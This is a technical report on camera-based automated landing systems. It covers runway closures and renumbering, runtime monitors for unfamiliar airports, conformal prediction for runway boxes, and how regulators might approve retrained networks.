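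The crew knew about the closure but thought they were on the parallel runway, 05L. According to the ATSB, investigators found that the airport had put no closure markings at the entrance to 05R, and that ICAO's rules did not require any there. A network that relied on crosses to recognize a closed runway would also have lacked that cue at the entrance.

### New numbers on old pavement

A runway's number can change even if the pavement does not, because the runway's magnetic heading changes slowly as the magnetic pole moves. Tampa renumbered its main runway from 18R/36L to 19R/1L in 2011. If magnetic north shifts by a tenth of a degree a year at an airport, each runway there will need a new number about once a century on average. At that rate, an operator using 4,000 runways would see about 40 renumbered each year.

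Renumbering a runway does not affect pose estimation, but software that reads the number to confirm that it has found the right runway would reject the correct one if its database were out of date.

Building a runway can create a greater danger by changing the name of an existing one. If an airport with runways 28L and 28R adds a third to their right, the old 28R becomes 28C and the new runway becomes 28R. A system with an old database that is assigned 28R would guide the aircraft to what is now 28C. That runway's width, position and slope would all match the database, so a map check would not detect the error.

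### How news of a change reaches the aircraft

Pilots learn of temporary changes mainly from NOTAMs, short text notices that authorities can issue at any time. In the United States, only the airport operator can close a runway or initiate a NOTAM about its condition. Recorded airport information, which pilots hear by radio or receive as text, repeats the most important changes. Permanent changes also go into charts and databases on the 28-day cycle, and into the FAA's Chart Supplement, an airport directory that comes out every 56 days.

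A change made at a random time therefore waits an average of 14 days for the next database and 28 for the next directory, plus the time suppliers need to process it. Airports can avoid this wait by announcing planned work early, but they can't do this for emergency repairs. The 28-day cycle also works poorly for short projects. Melbourne shortened its runway for three periods, of about six weeks, 12 days and a planned 22 days. The two shorter periods could each have started and finished within one cycle. During the six-week period, the runway's length differed between day and night, so a database with a single length would have been wrong for one or the other.

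Any of the three kinds of approval could have allowed landings during these works. Melbourne would probably be on an approved-airport list, the shortened runway was still longer than many open runways, and an ordinary map would have shown the normal thresholds. Each approval would need a rule that suspends it when a NOTAM changes the runway. The suspension would last until someone has entered the change and confirmed that the system can handle it.

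Software could apply such a rule more consistently than a busy crew. The dispatchers for both Melbourne flights had calculated with the shortened length, and the crews' performance software listed the shortened runway as an option, but the crews selected the full runway. A landing system that received the same data could select the shortened runway automatically.

The notice (NOTAM) announcing a runway closure may be missing. At Denver in 2001, a system failure affected the NOTAM about a closed runway, and a controller cleared a Boeing 757 to take off from it. A camera that could recognize a closed runway would be most useful in such a case because it would not depend on the NOTAM.

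### What developers have tested

There seems to be no public test of a runway detector on closure crosses or temporarily displaced thresholds, and no public dataset that labels them. Developers may have run such tests privately, but a regulator cannot rely on unpublished results.

The FAA study does not show how Daedalean's system would meet its requirement not to identify a closed runway as a runway. The database entries described in the study do not record whether a runway is open or whether its threshold is displaced. The sample requirements for the extractor do not mention closures, and the study does not describe any of the flight-test runways as closed.

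Public benchmarks could count a detector as correct when it marks a temporarily closed runway. Ducoffe and colleagues set conditions for LARD that cover the aircraft's position, the light and the threshold stripes, and a closed runway can meet all of them. LARD 2.0 probably includes some permanently displaced thresholds, because many busy airports have them, but its pooled score does not show how well detectors handle them. Its quality checks removed pictures without visible threshold markings, which may have excluded some runways under construction.

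A developer could begin by drawing closure crosses on existing test images. Most detectors would probably still mark the runway, since little else in the image would change. It would therefore be more useful to measure how far away a network trained on crosses can recognize them. For displaced thresholds, a developer could use NOTAMs to find where and when to collect real images. The developer could record landings on the same runway before, during and after construction, with pilots flying the aircraft, then check whether the reported threshold moved when the real one did.

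## Recognizing an unfamiliar airport in flight

One way to make landings at untested airports safer is out-of-distribution detection, which checks during operation for inputs unlike the model's training data. The system withholds guidance whenever the scene is unfamiliar, so if the check worked reliably, the worst result would be a refusal.

Rejecting unfamiliar scenes is a reliable safeguard only if those are the scenes the network gets wrong. At a desert airport, a network trained on green fields may misplace the runway, and a monitor that rejects the scene prevents the error from being used. But the network may also locate the desert runway correctly, and then the monitor prevents a landing unnecessarily. The most dangerous airport is one that resembles the training data but has, for example, paved shoulders that the network mistakes for runway, because the monitor detects nothing unusual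 and accepts the wrong position.

### Disagreement between networks

One way to detect unfamiliar input is to train several networks and see whether they agree. Daedalean's four extractors each output an estimate *μᵢ* of every runway measurement and a standard deviation *σᵢ* for its likely error. For a single measurement, the combined uncertainty is

*σ*² = average of *σᵢ*² + average of (*μᵢ* − *μ*)²

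where *μ* is the average of the four estimates. The first term covers difficulties in the picture itself, such as haze or a distant runway. The second is the disagreement, which should grow where the training data were thin.

Suppose each of four networks predicts an error of 0.4 degrees in its estimate of the edge angle. If the estimates are 6.6, 6.8, 6.8 and 7.0 degrees, the combined uncertainty is 0.42 degrees. If they are 5.8, 6.4, 7.2 and 7.8 degrees, it rises to 0.86 degrees. But if all four networks estimate 7.8 degrees when the true angle is 6.8, the combined uncertainty is only 0.4 degrees and doesn't reveal their shared error of 1 degree.

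Daedalean's monitor divides the uncertainties of the six measurements by their typical values in training, combines them into one score and rejects any picture whose score exceeds a limit. Balduzzi and colleagues note that this can also reject a familiar runway that is hard to see, and that the monitor could use the disagreement alone instead. They pair the score with simpler rules that check the aircraft's rough position and the picture's brightness, contrast and sharpness.

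### What Daedalean tested its monitor on

At the chosen limit, the monitor had a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.964. Recall is evidently the share of valid pictures the monitor accepts, since it rises when the limit is loosened. The monitor therefore rejected about 3.6% of the valid pictures, and 1.4% of the pictures it accepted were invalid. A looser limit would have raised recall to 0.991 but lowered precision to 0.876.

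The invalid pictures, however, were crops with no runway in them, not pictures of unfamiliar airports. The runway detector had produced these crops by mistake during flights. Telling a runway from a river is useful, but it is a different task from recognizing which runways the network can measure.

Balduzzi and colleagues counted the validation data as valid input, although about a sixth of those images show runways excluded from training. The test therefore scored the monitor as correct when it accepted unfamiliar runways. Even if every image the monitor refused showed an excluded runway, it would have accepted nearly four fifths of the images of those runways, assuming the test used all of the validation data. Errors on excluded runways were many times larger than on familiar ones, so a monitor meant to guard against errors at unseen airports should have refused far more of these images.

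The flight tests provide little evidence about recognizing unfamiliar airports, because Daedalean had not finished the monitor and flew with it switched off. The two refusals at Vero Beach came from confusion over the parallel runway, not from an unfamiliar landscape.

### Too confident at new runways

A monitor based on uncertainty can only be as good as the uncertainty estimates. If errors follow a bell curve and the estimates are right, 68% of errors should be smaller than the predicted standard deviation. Balduzzi and colleagues published the actual shares from one point in training:

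| Validation set | Threshold distance | Edge angle | Range over all six measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs from training approaches | 76% | 78% | 73–88% |
| Synthetic images | 87% | 87% | 84–88% |
| New approaches to Buochs | 80% | 77% | 69–84% |
| New approaches to Valkaria | 63% | 75% | 54–88% |
| New approaches to Brno | 28% | 42% | 23–96% |
| Runways excluded from training | 27% | 22% | 22–78% |

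The network slightly overestimated its errors on random photographs. On excluded runways, it greatly underestimated its errors in the edge angle, the measurement that the height estimate depends on most. Only 22% of those errors fell within one predicted standard deviation. If they followed a bell curve centered on zero, their true standard deviation would be about 3.6 times the predicted one.

The uncertainty rose at unfamiliar runways, but by less than the error did. On the same rough assumption, the predicted error in threshold distance was about three times as large on excluded runways as on random photographs, while the median error was eleven times as large. A limit on uncertainty might therefore catch some of the large errors at new runways, but the display would understate the size of the others.

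The network had trained on other approaches at Brno, yet only 28% of its threshold errors there fell within the predicted range, about the same share as on runways absent from its training data. This is a problem for any scheme that sorts airports into familiar and unfamiliar. The monitor would have been off at Brno if its approval had required it only at new airports.

Pooling the airports hides the network's overconfidence at new runways. In a later analysis of the validation data, which excluded one badly biased runway, the errors were 0.5 to 0.7 times as large as predicted, so the network appeared too cautious overall. Shrinking every uncertainty estimate to correct for this could make the overconfidence at new runways worse.

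### Distance from the training data

Other monitors look inside a single network. As a network processes a picture, it turns it into a list of numbers, called features, and similar pictures tend to produce similar lists. A monitor can store the features of the training images and measure how far a new picture's features lie from them. The Mahalanobis distance *d* does this with

*d*² = (*z* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *m*)

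where *z* is the new list, *m* is the average list in training and *S* records how the features vary together. Dividing by *S* means that a departure counts for more in a direction where the training images hardly varied. A second method uses the distance to the nearest few training images, which suits data that form several clusters. A third, box abstraction, groups the training features, records the smallest and largest value of each feature in every group, and accepts a new picture only if it fits inside one of the resulting boxes.

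*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes the most relevant published test, because none of its 79 test runways appeared in training. The researchers trained a small detector on 22 runways in LARD and counted a picture as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box with less than 70% overlap. They tried three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the stated limits. The second checked whether the picture's brightness, color saturation, amount of detail and number of edges were within the usual range for the training images. The third used box abstraction on the detector's features, storing only features from correct detections.

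The study gives the shares of all images that each monitor refused rightly and wrongly. From these one can calculate how often the detector was wrong on the pictures that each monitor refused and accepted:

| Monitor | Pictures refused | Wrong among those refused | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Position limits | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Picture properties | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
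| Detector features | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of the pictures and caught 48% of the errors. This is only slightly better than chance, since rejecting 41% of the pictures at random would have caught 41% of the errors. A system that flew on the accepted pictures would still be wrong on more than one in six of them.

The second monitor's result is the most relevant to the claim that refusing unfamiliar scenes makes new airports safe. It flagged nearly a fifth of the pictures as unusual, but the detector did almost as well on those as on the rest. The feature monitor did better, probably because its features reflect how the detector processed the picture. However, it checks the features behind each reported box, so it has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway entirely.

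Monitors that check picture properties work better against damaged images. With heavy noise added, the detector was wrong on 82% of the pictures and the monitor rejected every one. With moderate artificial fog, the detector was still right on 74%, but the monitor rejected 79%, most of them unnecessarily.

The detector was weak and the second monitor was deliberately simple, so improving both might give better results. The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many good pictures for a safety-critical system. LARD 2.0 would allow a stronger test. A developer could set the monitor's limit using some of the airports that Bougacha and colleagues held out, test it on the others, and report the results for each airport.

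### Boxes with a guarantee

Conformal prediction widens each prediction enough to contain the true value with a stated probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to boxes around runways in LARD.

1. The developer runs the detector on *n* labeled calibration images. For each side of the box, the score is the number of pixels by which the true runway extends beyond the predicted side.
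2. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate *α* and divides it equally among the four sides.
3. For each side, the developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position (1 − *α*/4)(*n* + 1), rounded up. With *α* at 30% and 399 images, this is the 370th smallest.
4. In use, the software moves each side of every new box outward by that amount.

The guarantee assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the 400 images is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank, so the chance that it is no larger than the 370th smallest calibration score is at least 370/400, or 92.5%. If each of the four sides fails at most 7.5% of the time, the chance that one or more of them fail is at most 30%.

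Zouzou and colleagues aimed for 70% and measured 74% to 77%, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels. The margins are useful because ordinary detectors often cut off a small part of the runway. With the margins added, one detector's score rose from less than 1 to 57 out of 100 on a measure that requires the box to contain the whole runway. Tripling the box, as Daedalean does, serves the same purpose but without a stated probability.

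The counting argument does not hold for a new airport. Suppose the 399 calibration images come from 20 airports and the next 540 from a 21st, where the detector always cuts off the same piece of runway. Those 540 scores could all be larger than the 370th calibration score, and the enlarged box would then miss part of the runway in every image. The 70% would still hold on average for images like those in the calibration set, but not for images from the new airport. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires calibration data that match the conditions in use, but do not report separating the data by airport.

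A developer could restore a guarantee by counting airports instead of images. The score for each airport would be, for instance, its largest error over a fixed number of approaches. With *R* calibration airports, even a margin set by the worst of them covers a new airport with a guaranteed probability of only

*R* / (*R* + 1)

A 95% guarantee thus needs at least 19 airports, a 99% guarantee needs 99, and a 99.9% guarantee needs 999. The roughly 130 held-out airports in LARD 2.0 could support a 99.2% guarantee, but only for other busy airports like them.

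A margin can be valid without showing that an airport is unfamiliar. In the simpler version that Zouzou and colleagues tested, the margin is the same number of pixels in every picture, so it is no larger for an unfamiliar airport than for a familiar one. A system meant to reject images of unfamiliar airports needs a measure that changes with the scene.

### Do the corners fit the runway?

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapted a check from satellite navigation to runway corners. Acubed supported the project. A satellite receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time. With a fifth, it can check whether the signals are consistent, and navigation engineers have long used this to detect a faulty satellite.

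Their network estimates the position of each corner in the picture and a standard deviation for it. Software finds the aircraft pose that best fits the corners' known coordinates, then calculates where the corners should appear from that pose. If *rⱼ* is the remaining gap in one picture coordinate and *σⱼ* is its predicted standard deviation, the test value is

*T* = sum of (*rⱼ*/*σⱼ*)²

If the predicted uncertainties are right, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*K* − 6 degrees of freedom, where *K* is the number of points. Each point supplies two coordinates, and estimating the pose uses six degrees of freedom. Four corners leave two degrees of freedom, so a limit of 9.2 gives false alarms on 1% of good pictures.

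Valentin and colleagues tested this check on an error their network sometimes made, placing the far end of the runway 184 meters too close. When they introduced the same error into all the validation images, the test values were clearly separate from the normal ones. The check doesn't need the true answer or a list of training airports, so it could catch some mistakes that look entirely familiar.

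However, a check with only two degrees of freedom does not catch many errors. It tests whether the corners form a rectangle and whether its proportions are right. If all four corners shift five pixels to the left, the software finds a pose with a slightly different heading that fits almost perfectly. Valentin and colleagues point out that the check fails completely when the corner errors are perfectly correlated.

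Mistaking paved shoulders for runway changes the runway's apparent proportions, so the check may detect it. Suppose the aircraft is one nautical mile from a runway 2,400 meters long and 45 wide, and the network includes 7.5 meters of shoulder on each side. With the LARD 2.0 camera and a standard deviation of one pixel, *T* rises by only about 1.9, well under the limit. With three times the resolution and the same accuracy in pixels, it would rise by about 17, usually enough to trigger a refusal. More points, such as the corners of the aiming-point bars, would also help, but only where the map gives their true positions.

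Overconfidence can make this check refuse more pictures, whereas it makes an uncertainty limit refuse fewer. If the true errors are 3.6 times as large as predicted, as Daedalean's edge angles suggested, and independent between corners, *T* is about 13 times too large and the check refuses some 70% of the pictures. But if the errors at an unfamiliar airport are systematic, such as when the network puts every corner at the edge of the plowed snow, many of them will fit another plausible pose and pass the check.

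The network's errors were typically less than one pixel, and its uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. But Valentin and colleagues split the images at random, so most validation runways probably also appeared in training. They warn that the network may make wrong predictions with high confidence on unfamiliar input. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) also reports good calibration for runway corners, and attributes it partly to landing scenes varying little in appearance. That explanation gives little reason to expect the same calibration at airports that look different.

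### Five alarms an approach

A monitor makes a decision on every picture, so errors add up even at a low rate. Over the 540 pictures of an approach, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about five false alarms. If errors were independent from picture to picture, 99.6% of approaches would have at least one. Daedalean's rate of 3.6% would produce about 19 per approach.

Refusing only after several alarms in a row would probably still cause many false refusals, because the extractor's errors stay correlated for about three seconds and alarms based on them probably would too. If alarms were independent, three in a row would occur by chance on about one approach in 2,000. But suppose an approach consists of 30 blocks of 18 pictures, and the pictures in each block raise false alarms together. Then 26% of approaches contain at least one false block, which is long enough to pass the three-in-a-row test.

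Voting over three separate blocks would reduce false refusals, but it takes nine seconds. In that time, an aircraft at Daedalean's average approach speed of about 35 meters a second covers 315 meters, and an airliner at 140 knots covers about 650. The alternative is to loosen the limit on the score. Keeping false refusals to one approach in 1,000 would then require cutting the false-alarm rate per block from 1% to about 0.003%, and the monitor would miss more real errors.

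### When the refusal comes too late

If the system withholds guidance two nautical miles out, a pilot has time to look for the runway or choose another. At 0.3 nautical miles, where Daedalean's guidance ends, a light aircraft on a three-degree path is about 45 meters above the runway and 25 seconds from touchdown, while an airliner is about 12 seconds away. If no pilot can take over, the autopilot needs another source of guidance for the climb and another place to land.

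Waiting for better pictures makes late refusals more likely. The valid pictures that Daedalean's monitor wrongly refused showed runways that were hard to see, very far away or very close. After a refusal at long range, the monitor may accept later pictures as the aircraft gets closer, which is a reason to continue the approach. But wrong refusals at close range happen just before landing, when they are most disruptive.

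A refusal also leaves the aircraft with less fuel. An aircraft might be 50 minutes from a listed runway and 10 minutes from an unlisted one. If it flies to the unlisted runway and the monitor refuses, the aircraft has used 10 minutes of fuel and may have up to an hour still to fly. The monitor cannot help with the choice beforehand because it needs a view of the runway.

Software could reject some runways earlier, while the aircraft is still cruising, by comparing their width, surface and lights with the tested limits. A developer could also run the network and its monitor on simulated views of every candidate runway beforehand and store the results in the database. These results would reveal only problems that the simulation reproduces, but the autopilot would have them before choosing a runway and using fuel to reach it.

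## Adding airports after approval

If an approval excludes an airport, or the monitor keeps rejecting its runway, the developer can collect images there and ask the regulator to add the airport. The amount of work depends mainly on whether the existing network already works there or needs retraining.

### What the data cost

Daedalean's preparations for its Florida flight tests give an idea of the work involved. Balduzzi and colleagues report that three two-hour flights produced about 40 approaches and 20,000 images. A trained person takes about 20 seconds to label an image, so labeling all of them takes about 111 hours.

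The runway was in view for only about one of the six hours. At that rate, collecting the 46 hours of runway views needed for a million images would take nearly 280 hours of flying.

Suppose a developer wants 20 approaches at each new airport. At Daedalean's rates, these would take three hours of flying, plus the trip there and back, and produce 10,800 images that take 60 hours to label. Labeling for a test can take much less time. The extractor's errors stay correlated for about 18 images, so labeling one image in 18 loses little information and takes just over three hours. Flying then costs more than labeling, especially if the developer has to return in other seasons.

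New airports also have to agree to the flights. Acubed's *Multiple Approach Flight Imagery & Data to Automate Commercial Aircraft Landings* asks them to take part in data collection for Wayfinder, Airbus's camera-based landing project. A twin-engine Beechcraft Baron flies several approaches at each airport, at different times of day and in different weather. It can fly approaches at 95 to 160 knots, which helps it fit in with other traffic. Acubed asks each airport for permission, free landings and a list of quiet hours. The busiest airports, where an airliner system would be used most, probably have the fewest quiet hours.

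### How much one more airport helps

Public flight-tracking data can replace some of the flying. For *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (2021), Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues collected the positions that Airbus A320s broadcast while landing at Lisbon. They divided the approach into one-nautical-mile steps and calculated the average and spread of the aircraft's height and sideways position in each. A flight simulator then rendered 8,000 images from positions that followed these statistics. The researchers suggest reusing one airport's statistics at another where tracking data are scarce. This should work for ordinary straight approaches, but an airport with a curved approach through a valley would need its own statistics.

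The study also found that when a detector was trained on a single airport, its average precision fell sharply at a simulated Paris-Orly, and at Hamad airport in Qatar it fell to a small fraction of the Lisbon score. Changing the clouds, the time of day or the aircraft's attitude reduced average precision far less. All the images came from the same simulator, so a change of software cannot explain the drop.

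Training a detector for one airport may take few landings. Lindén and colleagues trained a detector on seven videos of landings at Stockholm Skavsta, used two more to choose the best version and tested it on a tenth. Over ten such splits, the average score was 78.5 out of 100. That result applies only to Skavsta and only to finding the runway, not to measuring it.

No published study seems to vary only the number of training airports. A developer could run one with LARD 2.0 by training on 10, 20, 40 and 80 airports, with the same total number of images each time, and testing on the same held-out airports. The result would show whether a broader dataset could replace some airport tests. If, for example, the extra error at unfamiliar airports were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training airports, going from 14 airports to 15 would cut it by only 3%, and halving it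 would take 56 airports.

### Three changes under the present rules

A developer can add a runway to the database, test the existing network at a new airport, or retrain the network. Current rules would probably treat these changes differently:

| Change | Network | What the regulator would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Add a runway to the database | Same | A navigation-data update, if the approval already allows such runways |
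| Test at a new airport | Same | A revised flight manual or operator's authorization |
| Retrain | New | A design change, probably a major one |

In the United States and Europe, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major.

Database updates are routine, and under US rules pilots can load many of them from the cockpit without it counting as maintenance. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, uses the term "parameter data item" for a file that affects what software does without changing its code. A developer can verify a new file separately if earlier tests showed that the code correctly handles every permitted value. This is practical for runway width because the calculated distance is proportional to the width.

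A correct database entry is enough to add an airport only if the approval already covers untested airports, as a parameter-based or map-anchored approval would. The entry does not show that the network will recognize the runway.

If the system is approved only for listed airports, the developer would test the existing network at the new airport. The equipment stays the same, but the approval has to name the airport, much as airlines are authorized for Category III landings at individual runways. If the list is in the flight manual, adding an airport requires revising the manual, which would probably take longer than adding the airport to one operator's authorization.

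Retraining changes the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The fact that weights can be stored in a file separate from the code is a weak argument for treating them as a parameter data item too. DO-178C allows separate verification only if the developer can verify all the behavior that results from the file's contents, and no test could show that an extractor works with every permitted set of weights.

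Similarly, EASA's guidance on classifying changes generally treats a change to level A or B code as major unless it only moves a parameter within a range already tested. A change to level C code, the level Balduzzi and colleagues assign to advisory landing guidance, must be deep to count as major. It is unclear whether new weights in an otherwise identical program would count as a deep change, but treating them as one would be prudent because they can alter every output.

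The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) allows approved design organizations to certify certain major changes without a decision from EASA. EASA would probably want to review several retrained networks before leaving such decisions to developers.

### Where the new AI rules stand

Aviation does not yet have a final AI rule on how to classify a retrained network. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. The second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

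Until there are rules, applicants can use a concept paper on machine learning from EASA, whose worked examples include Daedalean's landing system. EASA says the paper is not definitive guidance, but the agency may refer to it in certification projects. A new EASA draft (2026) extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human present. Comments on the draft closed in August.

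In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It asks for evidence on change management and configuration control (tracking which version is in use). EASA does not say in the paper which updates would need a new approval.

A draft industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE comes closest to an answer. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, states that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. By that reasoning, a retrained network is new software, and the old network's qualification does not apply to it. The draft covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C, so it would not cover fully autonomous landing.

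The committee's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31. Supporting information and example uses are due in mid-2027.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. Daedalean's network is fixed, and retraining it on the ground would produce another fixed network. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so a developer cannot use it to show compliance.

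These questions may first arise with systems other than landing systems. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expects the first European approvals to go to systems that warn of runway overruns, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

### How retraining can harm old airports

When engineers change ordinary software, they trace which functions the change affects and focus their retesting there. They cannot do this with a retrained network, because the same weights process the images from every airport. Performance could get worse at any airport, so the developer has to retest the network at all of them.

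Adding an airport is most likely to worsen performance at the existing ones if the developer continues training on images of the new airport alone, since networks tend to lose what they learned earlier. Including the old images reduces this risk but does not remove it. Balduzzi and colleagues note that copies of a network trained from different random starting points have similar overall accuracy but fail in different cases. A new version could therefore fail at airports where the old one worked, even if its average score is the same.

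Suppose each version fails at its own random 1% of airports. The developer tests version one at 200 airports, finds two failures and lists the other 198. Version two will fail at about two of those 198, and those airports will stay on the list unless the developer retests.

Attempts to make a network generalize better can also worsen its results. In one experiment with the runway detector, Balduzzi and colleagues simplified the network and altered the training images more heavily. They later suggested the same two changes to reduce the extractor's errors at unfamiliar runways. In the detector experiment, the error measure got worse on both the training and validation images, and the gap between the two sets of results remained fairly large. Further changes narrowed the gap.

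Retraining can affect the monitor too. Daedalean set the monitor's limit at 0.66 times the 99th percentile of the uncertainty scores on the training images. Adding enough pictures of a difficult airport could raise that percentile, and the monitor would then accept pictures with higher uncertainty scores at every airport.

### Retesting without flying again

The developer can run each new version of the network on old recordings instead of flying to 200 airports again, because the network's output does not affect the pictures while a pilot flies the aircraft. Twenty approaches at each of 200 airports come to 2.16 million pictures. One of Daedalean's sample requirements allows 5 milliseconds per picture, so running four extractors one after another would take about 12 hours. Labeling one picture in 18 would take about 670 hours, but the developer could reuse the labels for every later version.

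Adding airports after approval requires keeping the recordings. Daedalean saves its 12-megapixel images uncompressed. At three bytes per pixel, 20 approaches take up about 390 gigabytes. Its storage system lets staff add files but not change or delete them. It also records which data and software versions produced each network.

A workable procedure could combine Daedalean's existing practices with some new steps. Steps marked "inference" are proposals that follow from the evidence above and are not taken from a published procedure.

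| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Record approaches at the new airport with the same type of camera as in service | Daedalean's practice |
| 2. Set some recordings aside, unlabeled, for the final test | Daedalean's practice |
| 3. Test the existing network first, and add the airport without retraining if it passes | Inference |
| 4. If it fails, retrain on images of old and new airports together | Inference |
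| 5. Compare versions on fixed validation sets | Daedalean's practice |
| 6. Keep a separate fixed test for each airport, with limits agreed in advance | Inference |
| 7. Reset the monitor's limit and test the whole system again | Inference |
| 8. Run the new version in the background while pilots fly with the old one | Inference |
| 9. Release it with its own airport list, and keep the old version ready | Inference |
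| 10. Watch for declining performance in service | EASA's 2026 conference paper |

The limits in step 6 need some tolerance. If two versions are equally good overall, about half the airports will score slightly worse with the new one by chance. A rule that no airport may get worse would therefore block almost every update. The regulator could instead cap the median error, the 95th-percentile error and any constant offset at each airport.

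Even with such limits, some airports will fail by chance. If each of 200 airports had an independent 1% chance of failing this way, at least one would fail in 87% of retests. The developer should have to leave a failing airport off the new version's list or retrain again, and should not be allowed to drop it from the test. The unlabeled recordings from step 2 guard against retraining until every airport passes, but once the developer has used them to choose between versions, the next release needs new ones.

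Recordings show an airport only as it looked on the day they were made, so new paint or lights require new recordings. They also cannot show how an aircraft behaves when the network is steering, because the network's errors would change the images that follow. Simulated landings or test flights would be needed to show that.

If the developer withdraws version two and returns to an older version, airports that passed only with version two have to come off the list. Aircraft running different versions therefore need different lists.

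An aircraft could instead carry both versions of the model and use each only at the airports where it passed testing. Adding a new airport then could not worsen performance at the old ones, because the aircraft would still use the old weights there. But the developer would have to maintain and qualify every version, and the software would have to determine which airport the aircraft was approaching before choosing a version.

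### Freeze the network or keep training it

Supporters of freezing the network would approve one version and extend its airport list by testing. Each flight then adds evidence about the same software. Suppose 100 aircraft each make two approaches a day with the system, and nobody finds a dangerous error in a year. If the approaches are independent and representative, those 73,000 approaches rule out an error rate above about one in 24,000, with 95% confidence. With a new version every three months, each version would be used for only 18,250 approaches, enough to rule out a rate above about one in 6,100.

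Supporters of regular retraining can reply that airports keep changing after a network is approved. The FAA is replacing approach lamps with LEDs every month, and airports are adding threshold stripes to meet ICAO's new standard. A frozen network cannot learn from these changes, or from the airports where it failed. The developer can also run each new version on recordings from earlier flights. If the network was not trained on those recordings, this recovers some of the experience lost in retraining.

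The developer and the regulator could agree on a retraining plan before the first approval. The plan would fix the network's design, the kinds of data the developer may add, the tests, and the limits. Updates within the plan would not need a full new review. US medical regulators already accept such plans for AI in medical devices. A new camera or an extension to night landings would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

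Freezing the network is the better default while regulators have little experience with retrained networks, because most additions would then require tests at only one airport. Retraining makes sense once enough airports have failed, or changed, to justify retesting the whole list. Adding 50 difficult airports in one retraining requires one full retest instead of the 50 needed to add them one at a time.
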